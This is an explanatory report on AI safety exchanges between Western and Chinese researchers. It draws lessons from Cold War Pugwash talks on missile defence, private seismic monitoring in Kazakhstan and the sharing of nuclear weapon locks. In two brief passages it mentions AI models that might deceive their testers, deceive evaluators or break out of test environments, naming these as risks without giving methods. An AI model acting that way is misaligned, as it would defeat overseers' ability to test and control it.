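# Scientific and safety exchanges with AI researchers in closed or restricted jurisdictions

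## What these exchanges are and how they might spread safety norms

Scientific and safety exchanges with restricted jurisdictions are talks, courses and joint projects that bring together AI researchers whom state secrecy, export controls or sanctions would otherwise keep apart. At one such meeting, held in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024, computer scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, discussed early warning thresholds, verification and AI safety institutes, and signed a statement calling AI safety a "global public good". Policymakers joined them on the second day and heard the statement directly from the scientists, according to EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). One of its proposals, according to IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024), was that governments should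 require developers to present strong evidence of safety before deploying models above a set level of capability.

A proposal of that kind could become a safety norm, which is a shared expectation about what developers or states must do to keep a technology safe, whether or not it is law. A restricted jurisdiction is a country whose AI researchers are constrained by their own government's secrecy and travel rules, by foreign export controls and sanctions, or by both. China is the main case, because it builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. People who organise exchanges hope that they will spread safety norms. Critics reply that exchanges also spread technical knowledge, and that governments adopt safety rules for their own reasons.

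### Forms of contact

These contacts differ in how open each side has to be. A private talk involves a small group and may leave no public record. A workshop usually produces some output. *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that over 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to a workshop in Singapore in April 2025, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting list of research problems. Conferences reach more people but don't commit them to anything. Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, ran a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026, and its *AI Safety in China* lists Bengio and the Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan among the speakers.

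In training courses, knowledge passes mostly from teacher to student. In joint research, the two sides share ideas, and often code and data, and co-author a paper. In shared testing, both sides examine the same model, or run the same tests and compare results. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties agree on a goal and pursue it independently, from collaboration, where they do the work together. A ministerial statement is an example of coordination. The paper's example of collaboration, a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, involves allies rather than rivals.

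Joint research between rivals is nonetheless common. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### Tracks one, 1.5 and two

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In track one, officials speak for their governments. In track two, the participants have no official role, though they may know officials well. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes track 1.5 as a mixture of the two, in which officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts.

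Only track one talks can commit a government, which makes them stiff. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Track two participants can think aloud because they can't commit their governments to anything. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to adopt the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, and to steer the group towards joint analysis of technical problems instead of bargaining.

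The tracks are harder to tell apart when one side's universities and companies have close ties to the state. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones, and they point to the same imbalance at the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed arms control from 1957. A well-connected participant can take an idea to a ministry quickly, but a foreign listener has trouble telling whether that participant is giving a personal opinion or following an instruction. The Venice meeting also mixed the tracks by bringing in policymakers halfway through.

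### Three kinds of restriction

Some governments restrict their researchers' contact with the outside world. North Korea is the extreme case, where the state decides who may travel and who may use the open internet. China does this to a lesser extent, requiring some AI researchers to get approval to travel.

Foreign controls deny researchers resources, of which computing power is the scarcest. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Controls can also apply to models. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 forced Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. Sanctions also bar dealings with named people and organisations.

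Many researchers face both barriers at once. A Chinese scientist may need their government's permission to attend a meeting and may find on arrival that American rules limit what the hosts can discuss. United Nations sanctions also restrict scientific cooperation with North Korea. It matters which barrier is in the way, because the US government can license an exchange but cannot give a Chinese or North Korean researcher permission to leave.

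The four countries differ widely in AI capability. The United States and China make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (September 2026). Russia's large technology companies, Sber and Yandex, train their own language models under sanctions that limit their supply of chips. Iran has strong university departments but little computing power. North Korea's work is the hardest to observe because a handful of state institutions do it and publish only some of it. An exchange with Chinese researchers might therefore affect how people build frontier models today. Exchanges with the other three are more likely to focus on misuse, scientific training and keeping a channel open.

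### From a conversation to a norm

For a meeting like the one in Venice to change what a laboratory does, several things have to happen, and each should leave traces.

Exchanges can spread safety norms by teaching researchers an argument. A researcher who hears why a model might deceive the people testing it, and finds the reasoning sound, may start working on the problem, and this would show in what they publish. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people who are already keen to improve AI safety. This makes for better talks, but it also makes later publications weaker evidence that the exchange had an effect, since those people might have written the same papers anyway. In China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small group of scientists was already voicing concern in the late 2010s, years before the best-known international meetings.

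The argument must then reach an official who can act on it. Senior Chinese figures attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and were among the signatories of a public statement on extinction risk. The Carnegie Endowment credits their involvement with making AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. Officials could therefore take up the subject, but this does not show that anyone had persuaded them. Experts may also struggle to find the right official. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither Washington nor Beijing has an institutional set-up that combines the capacity to test models with national-security authority and diplomatic coordination.

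Exchanges can spread shared terminology as well as arguments. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so two delegations can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Guest and colleagues suggest that experts write glossaries together, partly because writing them is itself a form of cooperation. If a definition from such a glossary later appears in a regulation, that is some evidence that the exchange had an influence, but the evidence is weak if the same term was already in published papers.

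A norm gains weight when a standards body writes it down. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued by a national technical committee, names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right of access, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Showing that a norm took hold would require evidence of what developers do.

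The slowest route is through students. Those who learn a way of working abroad, or from foreign teachers at home, may hold senior posts twenty years later. Technical expertise in AI has spread this way. Bucknall and colleagues recount that Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, that its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, and that in 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning. It is less clear whether safety habits spread in the same way.

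Exchanges might also spread safety norms without changing anyone's mind about the technology. Each side may hold back from safety measures because it assumes that the other will not reciprocate. Guest and colleagues think a published summary of a meeting could weaken that assumption by making it common knowledge that experts in both countries are worried. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) makes a similar case for official talks, arguing that leaders without information about the other side's testing will assume that it does none. Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other, but a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. That is worth knowing even if it does not guarantee action.

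### Experts who persuade, or experts who carry messages

The political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard expert-led version of this account in 1992. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share certain values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. The causal beliefs matter most because, when a problem is new and technical, leaders may not know what their own interests require. They turn to people who seem to understand the problem, and those people shape which options look sensible. In an earlier study of the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, Haas found that the governments in which environmental scientists gained access to decision-makers became the strongest supporters of the joint plan.

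The rival explanation is that states adopt a norm when it suits their interests, and experts serve as messengers who either float ideas the state can disavow or lend its decisions scientific authority. Sheehan favours dialogue but expects the most important decisions to be made within each country, on grounds of national and political self-interest. The events of spring 2026 fit this view rather well. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Trump administration had shown little interest in talking to China about AI until Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems, alarmed both governments. On that account, a new capability was enough to change minds without a meeting of scientists.

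Interest does not settle everything, because somebody still has to tell a president what a model like Mythos can do and which precautions would help. Haas's theory is about that kind of uncertainty. The source of an argument also seems to matter. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, argues on the Trivium China Podcast, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. If they are right, a Chinese scientist may be able to bring home an argument that officials would reject from an American diplomat.

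The two explanations lead to different predictions. If experts bring about change by persuading officials, new rules should appear first where experts have access, and should follow their reasoning even where it is inconvenient. If governments act out of self-interest, rules should change after incidents and advances in a country's own models, with or without foreign contact, and officials should stop listening once the advice becomes unwelcome.

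### What an exchange can cost

Governments' most common objection is that exchanges could leak capabilities. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems from accidentally revealing how advanced one's own systems are. The danger is real because safety work and capability work overlap. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Any estimate of the loss should also exclude capability that the other side would have gained without the exchange. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, requires access to the other model but no scientific meeting. In September 2026, American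 agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, which China denies.

A government can also use an exchange as cover by sending scientists abroad, letting them sign a statement, and citing both when critics ask about its rules. Outsiders can check for this by looking at what the country's developers do. According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year. The other five may have run tests without publishing the results, so the figure is a better measure of disclosure than of care. Sheehan sees a related danger in bargaining, because Beijing would probably carry out half-heartedly any safety measures it offered in return for looser chip controls. Sheehan thinks American negotiators should reject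 such a deal.

Participants also face risks. Outsiders may accuse them of dealing with an adversary, and officials may suspect them of running a private foreign policy. Guest and colleagues recall that some groups shunned Pugwash as too friendly to communism and others as too hostile to it, and that the Johnson administration avoided it for fear of political attack. In the most closed countries, visitors and local hosts may also risk arrest.

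### What would count as evidence of influence

Timing is simple to check, but it is easy to read too much into. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) states that unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019, helped prepare the official meeting of May 2024. The dates are consistent with that claim, but a dialogue that had already run for years would have come before almost any official meeting. The Los Angeles Times traces the same meeting to a decision by the US and Chinese presidents in California in 2023.

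Documents are stronger evidence of influence, especially when they share an odd phrase, an unusual threshold, or a list of risks in the same order. Drafts and minutes are better still. But the confidentiality that lets people speak freely also hides who introduced an idea, so the influence of the most successful private talks may be the hardest to show.

Testimony about an exchange's influence should come from both sides. Organisers have reason to exaggerate their influence because it helps them raise money, and officials have reason to present a borrowed idea as their own. A claim is much more credible when a participant in the restricted country who has nothing to gain confirms that a foreign colleague's argument changed a decision.

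The hardest question is what would have happened without the exchanges. Monthly output of frontier safety papers in China rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures in The Korea Times. Official American–Chinese talks on AI safety were halted throughout that period, so they cannot have been the immediate cause. Unofficial contact continued and might have contributed, as might the growing power of Chinese models, which gave researchers there more to worry about. To tell these explanations apart, one would need a comparison, such as Chinese laboratories with and without foreign contacts, or a record of who said what to whom. Memoirs and partly opened archives on both sides supply some of that record for the Cold War.

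## Soviet and American scientists on missile defence and nuclear testing

The Pugwash Conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned of the dangers of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists, a few of them Soviet, held the first meeting in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance then to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. People who met at Pugwash began to see each other elsewhere, and in the 1960s some of them formed a smaller Soviet–American study group on disarmament. Both groups discussed ballistic missile defence at length.

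### The case against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) destroys an incoming warhead before it lands. The American design of the 1960s, Nike-X, used two nuclear-armed interceptors, Spartan and Sprint. In *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*, Cleveland (1967) told the NATO allies that Spartan would intercept warheads up to 280 nautical miles above the earth and Sprint would intercept those that got through. Estimates of the initial cost ran from $4 billion to $40 billion. The Soviet Union was already building its own system around Moscow.

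American scientists argued at Pugwash that missile defence would speed up the arms race, even though a weapon that only shoots down other weapons sounds harmless. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a defence that can stop 300. The other side can no longer count on being able to retaliate as before, so it adds 300 warheads, or decoys to draw the interceptors away. If a warhead costs less than the interceptors and radars needed to stop it, the attacker can always afford to catch up, and the defender faces a larger arsenal after spending heavily.

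They also argued that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. Against a full attack of 1,000 warheads, the same defence would let 700 through. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 700 enemy warheads on the ground, the enemy could retaliate with only 300, and the defence might stop all of them. The defence would therefore be far more useful to the side that attacked first, and if both sides had one, each would have a reason to strike first. This reasoning conflicted with Soviet military plans, which at the time still called for a first strike if an American attack looked imminent.

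American officials accepted the arms-race argument more readily than the crisis argument. Cleveland told the allies that the Soviet Union would almost certainly respond to an American system. But he said that deployment on both sides "should not provide any temptation to strike first", because no foreseeable defence would come close to stopping everything.

### Kosygin's objections

Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) recall in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that the Soviet delegates, too, at first resisted the idea that each side's safety depended on the other's ability to retaliate, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of that year. Two American scientists who spoke to him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between.

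The Soviet government took longer. In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, discussed missile defence in London with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. According to the notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences would stimulate the other's offence, and he admitted that defences were costly. But he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy", because it seemed to him to favour offensive weapons on the ground that they killed people more cheaply. He said mankind could live in peace if all countries perfected their defences, and he expected any money saved on defence to go into offensive missiles.

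Cleveland said in a secret briefing a few weeks later that Soviet officials and scholars had heard the argument for years at Pugwash and similar meetings, and understood it well enough to publish rebuttals. The American government had no reason to flatter Pugwash in secret, so this is good evidence that the exchanges conveyed the argument. It is equally good evidence that the argument had not persuaded Soviet leaders by early 1967.

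President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried again when Kosygin came to Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons, not ABMs, were the underlying problem, and that he would consider limits only on both together. McNamara said that he meant both. Kosygin answered that afternoon that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that two days later he again objected that the Americans seemed to want talks only on defensive systems. He added that any discussion of cutting military budgets would be academic while the Vietnam War went on. Johnson asked several times when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts, but got no date.

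That August, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told his American counterpart that the Soviet government had debated ABMs at length, and that a diplomat could hardly answer the technical arguments that opponents, evidently the military, brought up. He also thought that McNamara had been much more convincing in private than before the large audience at Glassboro. A Soviet scientist who knew the subject and had a minister who would listen could answer the technical arguments that Dobrynin felt unable to answer.

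### From Glassboro to the treaty

Meanwhile, Rostow (1967) reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that in August 1967 McNamara was drafting a speech to announce a thin American missile defence system aimed at China. According to the State Department, Soviet leaders delayed arms talks by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968, on the eve of an announcement that talks would begin, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia.

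The talks finally opened in Helsinki in November 1969, under President Nixon. Declassified records in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) show that the White House had little interest in giving up missile defence. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in May 1969 that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest". He and Nixon wanted the Safeguard missile defence system, partly as a bargaining chip to win limits on Soviet missiles, but it survived in the Senate that August only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each country be allowed to defend only its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, but the Soviet delegation showed interest and confirmed its position in August.

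Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country two ABM sites, one around the capital and one at a field of long-range missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The treaty prohibited nationwide defences, a clause the Soviet side had proposed and the Americans readily accepted. It also barred ABMs at sea, in the air and in space. Kissinger defended the treaty to Congress in June 1972 with an argument already made at Pugwash, that limiting defences reduced the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles. The treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

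### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

*Unarmed forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case that these exchanges had an influence. It draws on Russian archives and interviews with Russian and Western activists and policymakers, and concludes that transnational networks played a crucial role "at times" by supplying information and ideas to a closed society and by encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones.

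On missile defence, Evangelista's evidence is strongest at the start of the chain. Two witnesses reported that the head of delegation changed his mind in 1964, though both were Americans who had been trying to persuade him. The evidence that Soviet leaders paid attention is also good. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the political leadership heard about the disagreement. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. Several of the scientists had personal or institutional ties to Brezhnev, to Kosygin or to the commission that handled arms control.

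There is much less evidence of what the scientists told these people. Evangelista found very little evidence of direct appeals to leaders. In an interview summarised in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), he had already said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. He later described a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, as particularly valuable. But Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support for Pugwash, so he had a strong incentive to make the conferences sound important. In *Pugwash literature review*, Rubinson (2019) lists the privacy of the meetings and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research on its influence.

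Emanuel Adler had proposed a somewhat different route in a 1992 article in *International Organization*, which applied Haas's idea of an epistemic community to American arms control specialists. In his account, they worked out the theory at home, the American government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. The experts did have access in Washington. The record of the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), called to discuss ABMs, lists the serving presidential science adviser and three predecessors among those present. But if Adler is right that the American government did much to spread the theory, Soviet leaders could have learned the argument from McNamara and the negotiators at Helsinki, which makes Pugwash less necessary to the explanation.

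Sceptics can explain the treaty without either route. Cost is the simplest explanation, but it can't account for the change by itself, because Kosygin knew about the cost in February 1967 and still defended ABMs. Doubts about the technology fit the dates better. In an August 1970 memorandum that Burr reproduces, CIA analysts noted that Moscow had cut back its system significantly, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the defences. If Soviet leaders doubted their interceptors, they gave up little by promising not to build more. By 1970 the Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so its leaders could accept limits without accepting inferiority. And they had a clear interest in stopping Safeguard, whose Spartan interceptor American officials considered more advanced than its Soviet counterpart.

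These explanations probably account for most of the Soviet interest in an agreement. They explain the clause against nationwide defences less well, since a government that only wanted to save money could have stopped building without proposing a ban. By proposing a mutual prohibition, Soviet negotiators treated the other side's defences as a danger in themselves, as the American scientists had been arguing since the early 1960s. Soviet planners could have reached the same view without help, and negotiators may have borrowed American language because it made a deal easier. The scientists most likely played a modest role, giving Soviet leaders a respectable reason for an agreement that those leaders had come to want on other grounds. Kubbig (1998) describes them as icebreakers but points to the limits of Pugwash as a forum, and Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call Pugwash's impact on world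 politics "modest".

State control of the Soviet delegation makes the evidence harder to interpret. The government decided who could attend, hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and kept the delegates under watch. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent. Delegates who departed too openly from the official line risked losing their places, but if they only repeated it, their Western colleagues would stop listening. An apparent change of mind could therefore reflect new instructions. The open quarrel of 1967 suggests that by then the delegates were not all following the same instructions, and other evidence indicates that control had loosened. The government's selection of delegates also explains why they had access to leaders.

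Western participants also faced some interference, though less. Evangelista and colleagues note that American delegates at times kept in close contact with the White House, and that in the early 1960s the State Department barred members of one government advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

By the 1980s Soviet scientists were arguing against missile defence to Americans. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a space-based shield against Soviet missiles. In response, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to American colleagues to ask whether they still opposed such defences. They did, and the correspondence led to a series of visits. Studies led by Roald Sagdeev, Velikhov's deputy, advised Moscow to develop cheap countermeasures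 instead of copying the American programme. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an account of these events by participants.

The visitors soon turned to nuclear testing. A 1963 treaty had banned all tests except those underground, where the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban. American opponents of a full ban claimed that a country could cheat by testing in a huge cavern, which would muffle the explosion 300-fold, and Soviet leaders feared the inspections the United States demanded. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, but Reagan declined to do the same. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences place seismic stations around both countries'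 test sites. Velikhov sought his government's approval over a weekend, and he and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement on 28 May.

American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July. They set up the first station at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site, then two more at Bayanaul and Karasu. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the equipment. The team first used portable surface seismometers, whose recorders took 100 readings a second, to find quiet sites. For the permanent stations, workers drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where wind and surface vibration would disturb the sensors less. The new recorders would take 250 readings a second. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million,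 largely from private foundations.

The fast sampling mattered because explosions and earthquakes differ most clearly at high frequencies. Von Hippel and colleagues reproduce recordings that a Norwegian array made in September 1979. A distant earthquake dominates the trace between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a Soviet test of only half a kiloton stands out as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. High-frequency waves fade with distance, so stations close to the test site can detect much smaller explosions. In July 1986 the Karkaralinsk station recorded a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away with clear energy up to 30 hertz, the limit of the portable equipment. The NRDC expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site.

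The stations could also help to settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield),

where a and b depend on the local rock. The rock under eastern Kazakhstan absorbs less energy than the rock under Nevada, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal. Suppose that b is 0.75 and that a is 0.3 higher in Kazakhstan. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula there would overstate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 60 kilotons would look like one of 150. Measuring how waves travelled through Kazakh rock would narrow that error. Gorbachev's moratorium meant that there were no Soviet nuclear tests to record in 1986, and in September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions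 to calibrate the stations.

### The governments' reactions and the official experiment

A leading Soviet scientist told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Moscow had approved the project to convince sceptics that monitoring inside the Soviet Union could verify a test ban. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised it in public, while others in the Reagan administration quietly helped, and DeWind's contacts sped up the permits to ship the seismometers. When Soviet seismologists asked for visas to choose sites in Nevada, the administration said they would also have to watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device that measures an explosion's size from the rate at which its shock wave crushes a buried cable. They declined, and the NRDC went ahead without them. Soviet scientists did not get to the Nevada stations until 1988.

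The stations impressed Congress more. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for one year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The NRDC reported that several moderate members, including Les Aspin, saw the stations as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. The NRDC was promoting its own project, but its report also recorded that House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn. Congress did not pass a law halting American tests until 1992.

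The two governments ran their own trial, the Joint Verification Experiment, in 1988. A Soviet team measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides used buried cables as well as seismic records. The results helped negotiators complete new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, which came into force in 1990.

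Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the NRDC's project, conclude that private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. The private stations came before the official experiment and showed that the Soviet state would tolerate American instruments and staff near its main test site. But Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a CORRTEX demonstration in April 1986, a month before the NRDC signed its agreement, and the official experiment gave the administration the method it had wanted all along. That experiment also supported a limit on the size of tests, whereas the NRDC wanted to show that a complete ban could be verified. The private project probably made the official one easier for Moscow to accept, but there is less reason to think that it changed Washington's aims.

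Velikhov's access to Gorbachev made it possible to set up the stations quickly in 1986. He had travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser after Gorbachev took power the following March. No Pugwash delegate of the 1960s is known to have had a comparable position under Brezhnev. But Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing nine months before Cochran made his proposal, so the stations served a policy Gorbachev had already chosen. Velikhov used his position again in 1987, when he took three members of the House to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the government began to dismantle the radar.

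## Sharing nuclear safety technology with Moscow

Equipment that makes a nuclear weapon safer is harder to share with a rival than the seismometers in Kazakhstan, which only recorded Soviet explosions from a distance. The United States had good reason to offer such equipment, because a stolen Soviet warhead, or one fired by a rogue officer, could have destroyed an American city. But an engineer who explains how to fit a safety device may also reveal how American warheads work or help the other side build better ones.

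AI researchers usually cite the example of the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States told the Soviet Union about these locks in the early 1960s, but refused to share them with China some thirty years later.

### A lock in the firing circuit

*U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), a New York Times article, describes the lock as essentially a switch in the weapon's firing circuit. The user enters a numeric code, and the right code starts a timer for arming and detonation. Most switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong tries. In some weapons the disabled switch also sets off a small explosion that wrecks the warhead. A thief with tools and time could bypass a switch near the surface, so designers bury it deep inside the weapon, and nobody can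 explain how to bury it without revealing a good deal about the weapon.

In 1960, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into the idea. The committee was worried about American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. A subcommittee inspected NATO bases that November and December and recommended electronic devices to improve custody. President Kennedy agreed, and *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962) committed the government to buy the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

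Kennedy's order covered weapons still "to be dispersed" as well as those already in Europe. That wording suggests that sharing locks carries a risk besides leaks. A government that trusts its locks can send weapons to more places and nearer to the front, and a rival given the same locks could do so too.

### What Washington told Moscow

Later accounts describe the disclosure to the Soviet Union differently. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" in the early 1960s, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls the episode cooperation. Officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had previously shared "ideas — but not technologies".

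The documents fit the officials' version best. Kennedy's order shows that by mid-1962 the United States had a programme it could discuss. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. An academic journal printed the speech the following year, and anyone in Moscow could read it. Neither document shows an American handing over a drawing or a device. "Basic designs" probably means the principle of a coded switch in the firing circuit, and "cooperation" suggests more mutual exchange than the evidence supports.

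The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its own nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear whether the American disclosure influenced that decision. Soviet leaders had always kept a close watch on the officers who handled the weapons, and they might well have wanted locks without any prompting from Washington.

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) why nuclear powers share safety technology with rivals in some cases and withhold it in others. He argues that the decision depends on the technology as well as on the wish to make a rival's weapons safer. If a device is simple, the donor can share the idea and leave the rest to the rival's engineers. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. To share that knowledge,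 specialists from both countries have to work together on details that reveal information about the weapon. Governments will therefore hesitate to share complex devices unless their scientists already know and trust one another.

Ding compares the Soviet case with the later cases of China and Russia in the 1990s and Pakistan after 2001. By then, American locks had become far more elaborate than the ones McNaughton described.

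According to Sanger and Broad, experts inside the Clinton administration feared that sharing PALs with China would improve its warheads and give it insights into how American systems worked. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) as a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear security that was eager to learn from the United States, which led in all three. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange on arms control and the protection of nuclear material in the mid-1990s, but it collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

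Cooperation on guarding civil nuclear material lasted longer. The two governments opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). The group helped bring experts from both countries to the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026 for a track two (unofficial) dialogue that has met several times since 2018.

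After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered offering PALs to Pakistan. Many of the government's nuclear experts were in favour because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Others feared that the technology would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and State Department officials ruled that a transfer would break both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. The Pakistanis also objected, because they suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their weapons.

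The administration chose to give Pakistan help that did not involve the warheads themselves. Over six years it spent almost $100 million on training, fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and detectors for nuclear material. Pakistan often refused to show where or how it used the equipment, because that would have revealed where its weapons were. "You are never sure what you really accomplished", a former official told Sanger and Broad. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reported that Pakistan's Foreign Office called their article distorted and exaggerated, and said the country's "red lines" on such cooperation had always been clear.

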